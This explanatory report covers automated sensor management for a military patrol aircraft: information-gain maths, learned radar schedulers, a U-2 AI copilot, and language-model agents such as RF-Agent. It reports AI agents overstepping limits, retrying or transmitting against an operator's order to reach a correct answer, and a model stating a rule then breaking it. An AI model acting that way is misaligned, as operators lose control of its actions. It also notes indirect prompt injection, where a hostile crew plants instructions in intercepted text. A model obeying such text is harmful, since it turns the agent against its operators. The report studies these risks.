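Uncertainty is 1 bit when two identities are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. At 67 per cent, the patrol's uncertainty is 0.92 bits, about twice the 0.47 bits it had before any sensor evidence, when it could be 90 per cent sure that the contact was a cargo vessel. The evidence so far has been useful, even though it has left the crew less sure of the vessel's identity.

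The expected gain from an action is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

G(a) = H(b) − Σ P(z | a) × H(b_z)

where b_z is the belief after result z. As before, the camera's software labels 80 per cent of warships and 10 per cent of cargo vessels "warship". Another radar look, independent of the first, would give a "warship" reading for 60 per cent of warships and 20 per cent of cargo vessels.

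| | Camera look | Radar look |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "warship" result | 57% | 47% |
| Probability of a warship after that result | 94% | 86% |
| Probability of a warship after a "cargo vessel" result | 31% | 50% |
| Average uncertainty afterwards | 0.57 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.35 bits | 0.11 bits |
| Time needed | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Expected gain per second | 0.017 bits | 0.022 bits |

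These gains are averages. A "cargo vessel" reading from the radar would leave the crew at 50 per cent, less certain than they were before the look.

### Why the objective is a human judgement

The camera removes about three times as much uncertainty per look as the radar, but the radar removes about a quarter more per second. An agent that maximises information per look will therefore use the camera, and one that maximises information per second will use the radar. Either choice can be correct, because the first objective suits a crew with one contact to worry about and plenty of time, while the second suits a crew with a queue of other contacts.

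The radar's advantage is also fragile, because its later looks partly repeat what the earlier ones established. The radar could take four looks in the 20 seconds the camera needs. If those looks were independent, they would remove 0.355 bits, barely more than the camera's 0.350 and well below the 0.44 expected from multiplying the first look's reduction by four. In practice they would hardly be independent, since a radar that misjudges a ship's size from one angle will probably misjudge it again five seconds later.

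Measuring information in bits also leaves out what the crew will do with the answer. Suppose the crew would fly closer only if the probability of a warship fell below 35 per cent. The camera has a 43 per cent chance of returning "cargo vessel", which would lower the probability to 31 per cent. A single radar look can lower it only to 50 per cent, so the crew would stay away whatever the radar found, and the radar's 0.11 bits alone have no value for this decision.

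The right objective depends on what the crew is trying to do and how serious its mistakes would be. It cannot be determined from the sensor data alone, so a person has to choose it, either during the mission or months earlier when writing the software.

### Rules, prices and planning ahead

The simplest agents follow fixed rules. A rule might send the camera to any contact whose emissions match a military radar and bring it back after 30 seconds. Operators can predict what such an agent will do, which is a considerable advantage, but the rule does not help much when nine contacts qualify at once.

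Constrained optimisation instead looks for the most valuable set of sensor tasks that fits within the limits. Merrill and Paley used it in simulation to assign several radars to targets, maximising information gain within each radar's resources (*Multi-Target Detection and Tracking in a Heterogeneous Environment with Multiple Resource-Constrained Sensors*).

An agent can stay within a limit on a scarce resource by subtracting a penalty from each look's information gain for every unit of the resource it uses. The penalty per unit is called a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. If λ is 0.02 bits per second of the operator's time, the camera look gains 0.35 bits but has a penalty of 0.40, so the agent rejects it. The radar look gains 0.11 bits and has a penalty of 0.10, so the agent takes it. At 0.01 bits per second, both are worthwhile. The software raises λ when the chosen looks take more time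 than is available and lowers it when time is left over.

An agent that considers only the immediate benefit of its next action is called myopic, or greedy. *GOSPA-Driven Non-Myopic Multi-Sensor Management with Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2025) notes that planning further ahead takes more computing but often gives better results. For example, for the crew with the 35 per cent threshold, two "cargo vessel" readings in a row from the radar would lower the probability to 33 per cent, enough to change the crew's decision. The chance of getting both readings is about one in three. A myopic agent that values only a change in the decision would never take the first look, because that look alone cannot change it.

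Exact planning quickly becomes impossible, though. With 12 possible tasks and two possible results for each, the agent has 24 branches for its next look, about 8 million for the next five looks, and 63 trillion for the next ten. At 20 seconds per look, ten looks cover little more than three minutes. The belief state grows too. *Sensor Scheduling for Energy-Efficient Target Tracking in Sensor Networks* explains that the value of a plan depends on a list of probabilities with one entry for every possible state. Twelve contacts that could each be a warship or a cargo vessel have 4,096 combinations of identities, even before the agent considers their positions.

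Engineers therefore use approximations. Policy rollout simulates each possible next action, follows a simple rule from then on, and picks the action with the best average outcome. *A Constrained POMDP Formulation and Algorithmic Solution for Radar Resource Management*, by Schöpe, Driessen and Yarovoy, combines rollout with a Lagrange multiplier to divide a radar's time among several targets. Monte Carlo tree search also simulates possible futures, but it mostly explores the branches that have gone well so far. *Non-myopic GOSPA-driven Gaussian Bernoulli Sensor Management* (2024) applies it to a single sensor.

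The need to plan ahead also depends on the sensor. *Information Acquisition with Sensing Robots* (2013) points out that a radar can switch between targets instantly, while a robot has to travel to its next viewpoint. A camera on a turret is in between. It takes time to swing from one side of the aircraft to the other, so the order in which it visits contacts matters.

### Learning to divide a radar's time

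Policy rollout has worked well for radar scheduling in simulation, but *Learning-Based Resource Management in Integrated Sensing and Communication Systems* (2025) argues that it relies on statistics collected beforehand, such as how noisy the measurements are, and may struggle when conditions change. The paper proposes reinforcement learning instead, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts a neural network to choose actions with higher long-term rewards more often. This may help with changing conditions, although an agent trained in a simulator also depends on what its designers put into the simulator.

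A group at Syracuse University has developed several versions of such an agent for a radar that has to search for new targets while tracking known ones. *Adaptive Resource Management in Cognitive Radar via Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Lu, Gursoy and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the radar can track up to five targets within 20 kilometres. In each 2.5-second interval, the agent decides how long to spend on each known target, and the radar uses the remaining time to scan for new ones.

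The state consists of 11 numbers: the uncertainty in each target's position, the time the radar last spent on each target, and the current value of λ. The action is a list of five tracking times. The reward is:

r = −Σ cₙ − β × N_miss − λ × (Σ τₙ / T₀ − Θ)

Here cₙ is the variance of target n's estimated position, N_miss is the number of targets the radar is not yet tracking, τₙ is the time spent on target n, and T₀ is the length of the interval. The share of time the agent may spend on tracking, Θ, was 90 per cent. The number β sets the importance of finding new targets relative to tracking known ones.

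Lu and colleagues set β to 20,000, so the reward penalizes a missed target as much as 20,000 square metres of position variance, the amount one tracked ship contributes when its typical position error is about 140 metres. A patrol crew would probably reject that weighting, since being unaware of a warship is much worse than misplacing it by 140 metres. But the agent cannot discover this, because it learns only from the reward.

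The last term enforces the time budget. After each interval, the software updates λ:

λ_new = max(0, λ + α × (Σ τₙ / T₀ − Θ))

In the experiment, λ started at 5,000 and the step size α was also 5,000. If the agent spends the whole interval on tracking, it exceeds its budget by 0.1 and loses 500 points of reward. λ then rises to 5,500, so the same excess reduces the reward by 550 points next time. The penalty keeps rising until extra tracking is no longer worthwhile. If the agent instead spends 70 per cent of the first interval on tracking, λ falls to 4,000.

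A multiplier penalizes the agent for exceeding its budget but does not prevent it from doing so. The trained agent stayed within its budget in most intervals, but not all. Occasional violations are tolerable when balancing tracking and scanning, but not when the agent is under an order not to transmit. Engineers should enforce such an order by removing the forbidden actions from the agent's options.

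The reward also depends on the number of missed targets, which is available in a simulator but not on a real radar. The agent can therefore learn from this reward in simulation and then use the finished policy elsewhere, but it cannot keep learning from the same reward in service.

### Results of the radar experiments

The 2025 agent kept more accurate tracks than a fixed schedule that divided tracking time equally, even when the schedule spent 90 per cent of its time on tracking. But the agent took longer to confirm new targets than schedules that spent less than 90 per cent on tracking. It had improved tracking partly by sacrificing search performance. Lu and colleagues suggest correcting this by raising β, which would change the objective.

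Their next version used a β of 30,000 and started a track after three detections in four scans instead of three in a row. In *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management*, Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2026) compared two learned agents with three baselines. One baseline divided tracking time equally, another divided it in proportion to distance, and the third used an optimiser to recalculate the best division at every step. The deep Q-learning agent chose each tracking time from a fixed list, while the deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) agent could choose any value and set all five times together.

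The table gives the combined penalty for tracking errors and missed targets, in thousands, so lower is better. The last column gives the average time to confirm a new target in the first scenario.

| Method | Equal priorities | Varying priorities | Manoeuvring target | Interference | Time to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG agent | 19.0 | 35.4 | 8.1 | 51.1 | 6.0 s |
| Deep Q-learning agent | 19.6 | 35.9 | 7.9 | 50.6 | 7.8 s |
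| Equal division | 24.2 | 41.0 | 13.7 | 55.7 | 10.5 s |
| Division by distance | 19.4 | 39.0 | 8.0 | 55.9 | 14.7 s |
| Optimiser | 18.2 | 35.9 | 6.7 | 50.5 | 20.3 s |

The optimiser had the lowest cost in three of the four scenarios. The distance rule came within about 2 per cent of the DDPG agent in the first scenario and slightly beat it in the third, because distance largely determines how hard a target is to track in this simulation. Echoes weaken so sharply with distance that a target twice as far away needs 16 times as long for an equally precise measurement. The learned agents beat the distance rule more clearly, by about 10 per cent, when some targets mattered more than others or when interference made some harder to measure.

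The learned agents confirmed targets faster than the three baselines, but they could also scan for longer when there was little to track. The baselines spent a fixed share of the time scanning whenever the radar was tracking anything. A simple rule that adjusted scanning time in the same way as the agents might have closed much of the gap. Oddly, the baselines' times range from 10.5 to 20.3 seconds even though they all spent the same share of the time scanning. Chance probably accounts for some of this variation, since only a handful of targets appeared in the test.

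Lu and colleagues also report that their agent took 1.9 milliseconds per decision, compared with 5.4 for the optimiser. Both are negligible in an interval of 2,500 milliseconds, though the difference could matter with many more targets. A stronger reason to prefer the learned agent is that the optimiser needs the noise statistics in advance. When the simulation increased the noise variance seven- or tenfold in certain areas without giving the agent this information, the agent responded to the growing uncertainty by spending more time on the affected targets. An enemy might exploit this behaviour by jamming the measurements of one target so that the radar spends less time on others, a problem the researchers leave to future work. Their ordinary targets also moved at only 0.5 to 2 metres per second, roughly walking pace, while the patrol's contact is moving at more than 7.

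An agent controlling a fighter radar must quickly decide where to point it next. In *Multi-Target Radar Search and Track Using Sequence-Capable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ewers, Cormack and colleagues (2025) simulated a radar with a nine-degree field of view and an agent that chose a new direction for it every 50 milliseconds. They rewarded the agent for looking where it had not looked recently and for reducing the uncertainty of its tracks. They compared three neural networks with always pointing the radar in one direction, pointing it at random, and sweeping the sky line by line, running 100 simulations of each.

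The line-by-line sweep was best at searching. For tracking, the best network had an average uncertainty score of 391, compared with 574 for the sweep, but the other two networks did worse than the sweep, scoring 727 and 765. The best network used self-attention, which lets it weigh the tracks on its list against one another. Results varied widely between runs, and the researchers trained each network only twice, so some of the differences may be due to luck in training.

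The experiment also shows that a good score can be misleading. The radar that never moved did surprisingly well on GOSPA, a standard measure that combines position errors, missed targets and false tracks, because it had so few tracks to get wrong. *GOSPA-Driven Non-Myopic Multi-Sensor Management with Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* uses GOSPA as the agent's objective, so engineers who do the same need to check what behaviour its settings reward.

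All of these experiments were simulations, and none included an operator. But Lu, Kalia and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management*, designed their agent so that an operator could choose the main trade-off, between tracking and searching. They made the trade-off parameter β an input to the agent and varied it from 0 to 300,000 to produce a Pareto front, the set of settings at which the radar cannot improve its tracking without searching less well. Their best agent used soft actor-critic, a learning method that encourages varied choices, and it achieved better combinations of tracking and searching than the DDPG agent or an equal division of time. Calculating the front for 60 values of β took 48 minutes. An evolutionary search that provided an upper limit on performance took 11.5 hours on ten machines with 128 processor cores each.

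Letting the operator choose a point on the front is sensible, because the machine calculates the possible trade-offs and leaves a person to decide which matters most. However, a β of 150,000 will mean nothing to most operators. They would need to see the choice in terms such as "find new ships four seconds sooner, with position errors 50 metres larger". The study did not test whether operators would choose well.

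None of the rewards in these radar experiments includes a target's identity, either. An agent trained on these rewards could find the patrol's contact and follow it precisely for an hour without helping the crew learn whether it is a warship.

### How one sensor cues another

Identifying the ship will usually take several sensors. In *Stone Soup Multi-Target Tracking Feature Extraction For Autonomous Search And Track*, Ewers and Anderson (2025) cite the mix of sensors on future military aircraft as a reason to develop learned agents. Their agents beat simple policies at searching and tracking in simulated airspace.

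An agent with several kinds of sensor can use a detection from one to decide where to point another, which is called cueing. Suppose the electronic support receiver detects the contact before the radar does, with a typical bearing error of two degrees. The camera has a one-degree field of view, so pointing it along that bearing gives only about a one in five chance of seeing the ship. A brief radar look in that direction could fix the ship's position to within a few hundred metres. The camera's field of view is about a kilometre wide at 60 kilometres, so it would then almost certainly contain the ship.

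Cueing a camera with radar is a good test of whether an agent plans ahead. If a successful camera look yields 0.35 bits of information about a ship's identity, an uncued look yields about 0.07 bits on average. A radar look that provides only a position yields none, so a myopic agent that counts only identity will skip the radar and point the camera at what is probably empty sea. An agent that plans two steps ahead can calculate that the radar and camera looks together yield about 0.34 bits.

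Cues also go out of date. At 14 knots, the contact travels half the width of the camera's field in just over a minute, so the agent has to act quickly or use the track's estimated velocity to update the cue's position. A cue that gives the image classifier the emitter label as well as the position also risks counting the emitter evidence twice.

In *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues (2025) simulated friendly drones defending an area against attacking drones. The system included ground radars that could rotate, and each friendly drone had a camera it could turn and a radar it could switch on or off. People helped train the agent by suggesting actions. The researchers report that this sped up training and improved performance, although too much advice could be as unhelpful as too little. The agent controlled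 the drones' movements as well as their sensors, so the results do not show how much its choice of sensors improved.

### The cost of transmitting

A radar look takes time, and the target may detect it. An agent can account for this risk by subtracting a penalty for each second of transmission. In the patrol example, the radar's advantage over the camera is only about 0.004 bits per second, so any larger penalty would make the camera the better choice on both measures. Nobody can say exactly how many bits a second of secrecy is worth, but leaving the penalty out in effect sets it to zero, and the agent will then transmit whenever it gains even slightly from doing so.

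An agent's choices can also reveal its goals. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) describes a way for listeners to estimate the reward functions behind an adaptive radar's behaviour from its emissions. If the patrol's agent looks more often at contacts that it suspects are warships, the crew of a warship with a good receiver might notice and realise that their disguise is failing. Adding some randomness to the radar's schedule would make this harder but would also send some looks to less useful places. The patrol's camera and receiver avoid the problem because they do not transmit.

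### Competing requests for the camera

If the crew requests camera looks at eleven contacts and each look takes 20 seconds, the camera needs nearly four minutes to finish. A ship moving at 14 knots travels about 1.6 kilometres in that time.

Information gain can put these requests in an order that the crew would find absurd. Suppose another contact is equally likely to be a trawler or a tug, and a ten-second look would settle which. That look would gain one bit, or 0.1 bits per second, compared with 0.017 for the possible warship. An agent that maximised information gained per second would therefore look at the trawler or tug first. To put the possible warship first, somebody would have to value each bit of information about it roughly six times as highly.

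Lu and colleagues gave their 2026 radar agent weights of this kind. A target more than 10 kilometres from both the radar and a protected site had a weight of 1. Within 10 kilometres of either, the weight started at 5 and rose to a maximum of 10 as the target approached. The agent learned to spend more time on heavily weighted targets, which sometimes left less time for scanning. The weights worked as intended, but an operator who did not know about them might be puzzled when the agent suddenly began spending much more time on a ship that had crossed the 10-kilometre threshold.

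An agent has also settled competing requests for a radar on a real aircraft. On 15 December 2020, a U-2 spy plane flew with an agent called ARTUµ, which shared the plane's radar with the pilot. The agent looked for missile launchers while the pilot watched for hostile aircraft. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AI Copilot*, ARTUµ had trained on more than half a million simulated runs. The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane’s Sensors* (2020) reports that Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, wrote that the agent made the final decisions on dividing the radar's time, "with no pilot override". Engineers had blocked the agent's access to other subsystems.

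Unlike the radar simulations, this test had a pilot who needed the same sensor as the agent. The pilot said the agent had performed well but its role was "very narrow". The Air Force said the two had achieved the mission's objectives, but its account doesn't include figures for how well the agent divided the radar's time or compare the agent with either a pilot doing the same job alone or a simple rule.

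## What changes when the agent is a language model?

The radar agents in the simulations took a short list of numbers as input, and an operator could redirect them only by changing a setting such as β. An agent built on a language model accepts instructions in ordinary words. The patrol's operator might type, "Find out whether the northern contact is a warship, but stay off the radar unless you need it." Each time it reads an instruction during the mission, the model has to determine details such as how certain the answer must be and what counts as needing the radar. Engineers settle such details for a conventional controller when they write its software.

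### From words to sensor tasks

A language-model agent consists of the model, a set of software tools, and a loop that connects them. The loop sends the model the operator's instruction and a description of each tool. The model replies with text that names a tool and its settings, such as the camera with a bearing and a duration. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the numerical result to the conversation. The model then reads the conversation again and either calls another tool or writes its final answer.

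For example, the model might begin with the camera. If the image classifier returns "cargo vessel", the fusion software lowers the probability of a warship from 67 to 31 per cent. The model can then report a probable cargo vessel or ask for a radar look. If the operator had asked for 90 per cent certainty, the model would have to ask for the look, but the operator said only "unless you need it", which leaves the decision to the model.

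The 31 per cent should come from the fusion software, not the model. A language model predicts likely text, so it can produce a plausible number without calculating anything, and the operator cannot tell from the sentence whether the number was calculated. A calculation tool always gives the same output for the same input, and engineers can test it separately from the model.

### An agent that chooses how to process radar signals

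*Small Language Model Enabled Autonomous Agent for Language-Conditioned Cognitive Radar* (Ahmad, Zaman and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the tools matter. The agent controls the processing for a simulated radar with 16 antenna elements in a row. Weighting the elements' signals differently lets such a radar receive well from one direction and barely at all from another, where there may be a jammer. There are several standard methods for doing this and for estimating where a signal comes from, but each fails under certain conditions, so the agent has to pick a suitable one.

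The model, Qwen3.5, has 9 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a local computer without sending sensitive data elsewhere. It had no special training in radar. A long prompt described when each method works, listed physical limits that the model had to stay within, and instructed it not to do arithmetic. The loop allowed at most eight steps.

The researchers wrote ten versions of a request for each of six task types and ran each version three times, for 180 trials. A typical request was to track a target at 10 degrees despite a strong jammer at −20 degrees. They compared the full agent with a keyword-matching controller and with two versions of the agent, each missing one component.

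| Version | Chose an acceptable method | Invented no numbers | Succeeded overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword controller | 15.0% | 100.0% | 15.0% |
| Model with tools but no radar prompt | 67.8% | 90.6% | 52.8% |
| Model with radar prompt but no tools | 96.1% | 52.8% | 52.2% |
| Full agent | 91.1% | 98.9% | 86.1% |

Without tools, the model named an acceptable method slightly more often than the full agent, but it made up numbers in almost half of its answers. Its overall score is also too high, because it produced no radar results for the researchers to check. The keyword controller was a weak baseline that made a valid tool call for only a fifth of the requests, so the comparison is little evidence of how the agent would perform against a carefully written set of rules.

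The full agent failed 25 times. It chose the wrong method in 16 of these trials, and in the other nine it chose an acceptable method but got a bad result. Eight of the wrong choices involved MUSIC, a direction-finding method that needs many samples. The model repeated its prompt's warning about this, then used MUSIC on too few samples. When a request included the phrase "junk everywhere off-axis", the model sometimes made up a list of directions to suppress. Three times it entered +30 decibels instead of the requested −30, and the tool returned no usable answer. In five trials the direction estimates were wrong by 16 to 35 degrees. At 60 kilometres, an error of 16 degrees puts a ship's estimated position about 17 kilometres from its true one.

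The tools calculated correctly in these cases, but the model had given them the wrong settings or chosen an unsuitable method. Leaving calculation to tools therefore removes most invented numbers, but it does not prevent these errors.

The agent was also slow, taking 9 to 13.5 seconds per task, nearly all of it to generate text. The learned radar scheduler in the previous section needed 1.9 milliseconds per decision. A language model like this could plausibly choose a processing method or set an objective every few minutes, but a faster controller would have to schedule the individual looks.

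### RF-Agent and the difference between obeying and being right

The radar agent chose how to process data but not what to collect. *RF-Agent* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model choose what a radio receiver collects. The agent must determine whether a band of spectrum contains an anomalous signal, such as interference. The receiver can observe only part of the band at a time, so the agent chooses among six views. In the main test, it has at most four attempts.

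The model picks one of four labels: search somewhere new, refine a detection, gather more evidence, or stop. Ordinary software turns the label into a receiver setting, so the model never names a frequency itself. A fixed detector then reports whether that view looks anomalous. When the agent stops, a formula determines the report. It declares an anomaly if there are enough positive views, declares the band normal if there are enough normal views and no positive ones, and otherwise abstains.

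Instructions differ in how many detections they require, whether the agent should retry after a failed measurement, and when it must stop. Zhang and colleagues first trained the model, Qwen3-8B, on 20,000 example decisions. They then added 10,000 examples that paired different instructions with the same situation. For example, after a timeout, the agent should retry under one instruction but give up under another.

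An agent can reach the right answer by disobeying. Suppose the operator says to stop after any failed measurement. The first attempt times out, the agent tries again, and it finds the interference. The report is correct, but the agent has kept using a receiver that it was supposed to release. On the patrol aircraft, the equivalent might be a correct identification that relied on a forbidden radar transmission. Zhang and colleagues therefore score compliance and correctness separately and then count the episodes that achieve both:

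J = (1/N) Σ C × R

For each of the N episodes, C is 1 if the agent followed the instruction and 0 if it did not, and R is 1 if the report was correct and 0 otherwise.

Their test set, ActiveRF-AD, contains 24,300 simulated scenes, half of them with an anomaly. The main test used 120 of the scenes with 13 instructions each, making 1,560 episodes.

| Controller | Followed the instruction | Correct report | Both | Attempts per episode |
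|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before the paired examples | 86.4% | 72.5% | 65.1% | 2.75 |
| RF-Agent, after the paired examples | 99.2% | 72.8% | 72.1% | 2.71 |
| Word-statistics router | 100.0% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 2.70 |
| Fixed policy that uses every attempt | 85.4% | 77.9% | 66.9% | 4.00 |

An evaluation based only on correct reports would have shown almost no benefit from the extra training, which raised them by 0.3 percentage points but cut the number of episodes with a correct report and a broken instruction from 115 to 10. It would also have ranked the fixed policy first, although that policy did not take the operator's instructions into account.

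In 27 per cent of episodes, RF-Agent followed its instructions but gave a wrong report or none. Better language understanding would not have helped much, because even a hand-written reference policy that followed the prescribed choices exactly gave a correct report in only 73.3 per cent of episodes. The detector and the limited number of attempts account for most of the remaining failures.

The case for using a language model here is weaker when RF-Agent is compared with the router. The router uses word frequencies in the instruction to select one of seven hand-written policies, and it did about as well as RF-Agent with a fraction of the computation. RF-Agent did better on a narrower test of paired cases in which only the instruction differed. It made both choices correctly in 96 per cent of pairs, compared with 89 per cent for the router, whose errors on individual decisions all came from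 one rewording of an instruction. The language model therefore copes somewhat better with unfamiliar phrasing, but this did not produce more successful episodes in the main test.

RF-Agent did much worse on unfamiliar combinations of requirements. In 88 episodes of the main test, it always retried after a recoverable failure when it was required to. Zhang and colleagues then wrote four new tasks, one of which required two confirming detections as well as a retry after failure. This time RF-Agent broke the retry requirement in all 132 episodes where it could have complied. Operators will combine requirements in ways that the training examples do not, so this result matters more for real use than the 99.2 per cent.

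Two other ways of training the agent gave worse results. When the researchers trained a version to choose receiver views directly instead of picking one of four labels, about 80 per cent of its episodes ended in an invalid output. With three attempts allowed, it achieved both goals in 9 per cent of episodes, compared with 67 per cent for the version with labels. The researchers also tried further training that rewarded good detection results without checking compliance. Compliance fell to 96.1 per cent, and the share of episodes that achieved both goals fell to 68.8 per cent.

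### Who takes the initiative, and who interprets?

Some critics see a deeper problem than error rates. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that language-model agents move initiative and interpretation from people to software. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. In her account, a conventional system asks for human input at points its designers fixed in advance, such as when confidence drops below a threshold. A language-model agent can instead choose to ask, task another sensor, or accept lower confidence because a similar case turned out well.

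Such an agent could also read a patrol report, a drone's video and an intercepted request for fuel, and infer what they mean together. It would then have decided what to collect and how to interpret it before a person saw any result. Davidovic adds that the agent breaks a commander's order into smaller goals, which may depart from what the commander meant, and that its memory of past missions changes how it interprets new orders.

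Davidovic then applies a minimum standard for human control, which is that human judgement must form part of the explanation for what happened. Data fusion largely determines which target a force strikes. She argues that if an agent makes the judgements at that stage, a person's final approval explains very little. She compares the person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect because a police officer left out the alibi. The officer's omission explains the mistake, not the prosecutor's signature. She concludes that forces cannot justifiably use such agents for fusion and battle management in lethal operations under current or foreseeable conditions.

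Only part of this shift has been demonstrated. RF-Agent takes the initiative in a limited way, by looking again or stopping without asking. Radar agents that used no language, including ARTUµ on the U-2, also took the initiative, so that part of the shift doesn't need a language model. Interpreting instructions is newer, and the invented list of directions for "junk everywhere off-axis" shows that it can go wrong. Interpreting unstructured reports is still a projection, since both models read tidy outputs from tools. Neither system carried memories from one mission to the next.

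Davidovic's main example is Lattice, the command software made by the defence company Anduril, but she acknowledges that there is no public evidence that it has a language-model agent at its core. Her forecast rests largely on what such agents could do and on what armed forces say they want. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) note that the US Department of War launched "Agent Network" in June 2026 to have agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The announcement shows that the demand is real, but not how well the system works.

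The prosecutor comparison also applies to much older software. A detector discards weak echoes and gating discards unlikely pairings, so operators have always reasoned over a selection made by a machine. But engineers can write down a detector's threshold and examine it before the mission, while a language model's criterion may change between cases. This is a good reason to worry about such agents, but it does not show that human judgement becomes ineffective whenever one is involved.

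Richard and colleagues reach a similar concern by asking how these systems could be tested. They point out that choosing which sources to query is a kind of decision right. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains the picture for a group of warships and queries radars, aircraft and acoustic sensors to fill the gaps it finds. If it overlooks a gap, nothing prompts it to send a sensor there, and the picture may look complete. When the watch changes, the agent passes on its inferences together with its observations, so the new officer may be unable to tell whether a camera saw containers on a ship's deck or the agent assumed the ship was a freighter because it had been identified as one the day before. Current practice would not call for a new test, because the software version has not changed.

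These scenarios are illustrative, and Richard and colleagues state that they did no empirical testing. They do cite existing research on indirect prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions contained in text that the agent retrieves. A Kalman filter is not vulnerable to this attack because it doesn't process text. In electronic intelligence, an enemy writes some of the text, so a hostile crew could put such an instruction in a message that it expects the patrol to intercept.

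### Keeping the agent's choices open to review

Engineers can answer part of Davidovic's argument through design. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas et al., 2026) describes a prototype for search and rescue and for guarding industrial sites. One language-model agent breaks the operator's command into sub-tasks, and others look up places on a map, keep the schedule, and prepare the drones' movements. Conventional tools with predictable outputs do the spatial calculations. The operator must approve a preview before any drone moves, and another agent then stores a summary of what happened. The prototype has controlled real ground vehicles and drones, but this is a position paper with no measurements of how often operators catch a bad plan.

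The radar and spectrum experiments give this approach some support. Ahmad and colleagues save every message and tool setting, so an engineer can find errors such as the +30 that should have been −30. RF-Agent's four labels prevented most of the invalid actions that occurred when a model chose receiver views directly. An independent auditing program traced all 13 of RF-Agent's violations in the main test to stopping too early.

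Davidovic objects that a language model would end up interpreting even the written rules about when to consult a person. Whether it does depends on the design. In RF-Agent, ordinary code enforces the limit on attempts, so the model cannot exceed it. But RF-Agent relies on the model to follow instructions to stop early, and the auditor only records a violation afterwards.

Records of an agent's reasoning are less trustworthy than records of its actions. The radar agent recorded why MUSIC needed better data, then used MUSIC anyway. RF-Agent attaches a reason code to each action, but Zhang and colleagues did not score whether the codes made sense. The stored summaries in the drone prototype have a related weakness because a language model writes them and the coordinating agent later relies on them as context.

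The auditor also needed a formal version of every instruction, which the researchers supplied. In service, somebody would have to translate the operator's words into that form. Zhang and colleagues suggest using templates or asking the operator to confirm the translation. On the patrol, the operator could confirm "continue until 90 per cent certain, with at most one radar look" before the agent starts. This would let the operator correct the interpretation in time, and would take far less time than approving every look. The display would also need to list the contacts the agent had decided to ignore, because the confirmation would not reveal them.

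### Tests with operators

No published test appears to have had trained operators work with a language-model agent across radar, electronic support and imaging sensors. The closest experiments with people mostly involve robots. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) reports that, in a simulated search-and-rescue task, guidance from a language model helped participants rescue more victims per step but not more in total. Experts appeared to keep checking their surroundings, while novices relied more on the guidance.

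Other studies looked at operators who correct an agent's plans. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) reports that a drone planner successfully revised 97 per cent of the plans that operators flagged. The figure leaves out any bad plans that the operators failed to notice. In an experiment with 18 volunteers, *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) found that the volunteers' heart rate and skin conductance rose when resources were missing and they had to direct robots to find alternatives.

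The closest study with military analysts compared them with the agent instead of having them use it. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026), in *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, built a system that searches a Brazilian Air Force manual on identifying radars, antennas and command posts. Four image analysts and the system separately took the same ten-question test on waves and antennas. Three analysts answered every question correctly, and the fourth analyst and the system each got eight right. The analysts took 26.5 minutes on average. The system took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer, and 20.3 minutes when it also wrote the justifications that an analyst would need to check its work. Dantas and colleagues plan to have the same analysts write reconnaissance reports with the system's help and to measure their workload and trust.

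## How is the work divided between operator and agent?

An agent that controls sensors may do anything from listing options to acting without telling anybody. Engineers describe the choice as a level of automation, and many discussions start from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, in *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), reproduce it in roughly this form:

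| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, so the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
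| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system. In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues separated four functions that a machine can perform: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can choose a different level for each. On the patrol aircraft, the radar's detector works near the top of the scale, since nobody approves individual echoes, while the decision to fly closer to a ship may stay at level 1. According to Rebensky and colleagues, Parasuraman's group advised allowing high levels for acquiring and analysing information, but lower ones for deciding and acting when mistakes could be serious.

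This advice is harder to apply to sensor management than it looks, because acquiring information also means deciding what to ignore. While the camera is pointed at one ship for 20 seconds, it is not looking at the other ten contacts. A designer who automates acquisition because it seems harmless also automates the decision to ignore them.

Another approach is to give each side the work it does best. Preece and Cerutti (2019), in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, repeat a 2012 list that credits machines with handling large volumes of data and with "bias-free analysis", and people with perception, creativity, social awareness and broad background knowledge. Parts of the list no longer hold, because software now recognises many objects in pictures and a classifier trained mostly on merchant ships is biased. Background knowledge is a better reason to involve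 people, because a crew may know things that no sensor has measured, such as that a friendly frigate left port that morning.

### Three schemes for the patrol crew

Most designs for sensor agents fall between levels 4 and 7. The agent may advise (level 4), act after approval (level 5), or act unless stopped (level 6, or level 7 if the operator can reverse the action afterwards). The table applies these schemes to the contact that may be a warship.

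| Step | Agent advises | Agent acts after approval | Agent acts unless stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track the contact | Agent | Agent | Agent |
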